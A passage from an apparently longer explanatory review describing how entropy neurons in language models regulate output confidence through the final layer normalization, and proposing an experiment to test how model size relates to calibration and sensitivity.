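Language models have components that change the model's confidence with little effect on its answer. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied entropy neurons, units in the last feed-forward block that make the output probabilities more or less even. They found these neurons in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 7B.

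Entropy neurons work through the final layer normalization and the unembedding matrix that follows it. Layer normalization rescales the residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector to logits, but a few directions of the vector have almost no effect on them (about a dozen of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small). When an entropy neuron adds to the vector in these directions, the rescaling shrinks the part that does affect the logits.

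Suppose the useful part of the vector has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4. The total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the useful part is 0.6 of the total. If an entropy neuron raises the ignored part to about 9.5, the total becomes about 10 and the useful part is only 0.3 of it. This halves all the logits, as a temperature of 2 would, so confidence falls but the answer stays the same.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues fixed individual neurons at their average activation and measured the change in the model's loss, with and without letting the normalization adjust. The adjustment accounted for a large part of the change in loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

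Entropy neurons respond to the input, unlike a fixed temperature. When GPT-2 small was given a passage of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, it became much more confident during the copy. One entropy neuron limited this confidence. Keeping that neuron's activity at its earlier average reduced the output's entropy by up to 70%. Its activity fell when the researchers disabled attention heads that detect repeated text. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly increased the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

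Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that move the output toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Those frequencies are the best constant guess for a language model, so these neurons can produce a drift like the one Kang and colleagues observed in other networks.

Confidence therefore depends on more than how finely a model distinguishes its inputs. A model can respond strongly to a change in the text and still be overconfident in its new answer, or it can keep its answer and become less confident in it. The study doesn't show whether larger models use these neurons more effectively, and the effects it reports vary among models.

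*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) concludes that entropy neurons can't account for the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models. It selected ten entropy neurons in the last layer of each model and found that the base and post-trained versions mostly had the same ones, with very similar properties. But it identified and compared the neurons by their output weights, and post-training could still change how strongly the earlier layers activate them.

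### An experiment that could test the link to size

None of the studies of size described so far fully tests premises A and B together. Guo and colleagues measured calibration at different sizes, and Novak and colleagues measured sensitivity, but neither study measured both. Matta and colleagues came closer by testing some of the same language models for both calibration error and changes in confidence between paraphrases. When they measured confidence by agreement, the larger model had more calibration error in both the Llama and the Gemma pair, but its confidence changed more between paraphrases in one pair and less in the other. Two pairs are too few to establish a pattern, and paraphrases don't test how models respond to changes in meaning.

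A better experiment would train models on the same data, varying width at a fixed depth and depth at a fixed width, with several training runs at each size. The Pythia models would be an easy starting point, although their width and depth change together and the smallest ones would get few questions right. Each question would need a paraphrase with the same answer, an altered version with a different answer, and a harder version. The experiment would measure each model's accuracy, mean confidence and AUROC. With 2,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 1 percentage point.

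Sensitivity takes more care to measure, because high confidence alone can make the output probabilities respond less to changes in the input. One solution is to divide the change in the logit gap by the gap's average size. In the network that reduces pictures to +1 or −1, the gap changes by 2w when h changes sign and has an average size of w, so the ratio is 2 for every w. Scaling up the logits would leave the ratio unchanged, but a real loss of sensitivity would lower it.

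If premise B is right, models that respond less to changes of meaning should be more overconfident than equally accurate models that respond more. If inflated logits cause the overconfidence instead, this measure of sensitivity should not predict it, and fitting a single temperature for each model should remove most of the overconfidence on the original questions. The two-point network suggests a third possibility, that sensitivity makes no difference on questions like those in training, but less sensitive models become more overconfident when the questions get harder.
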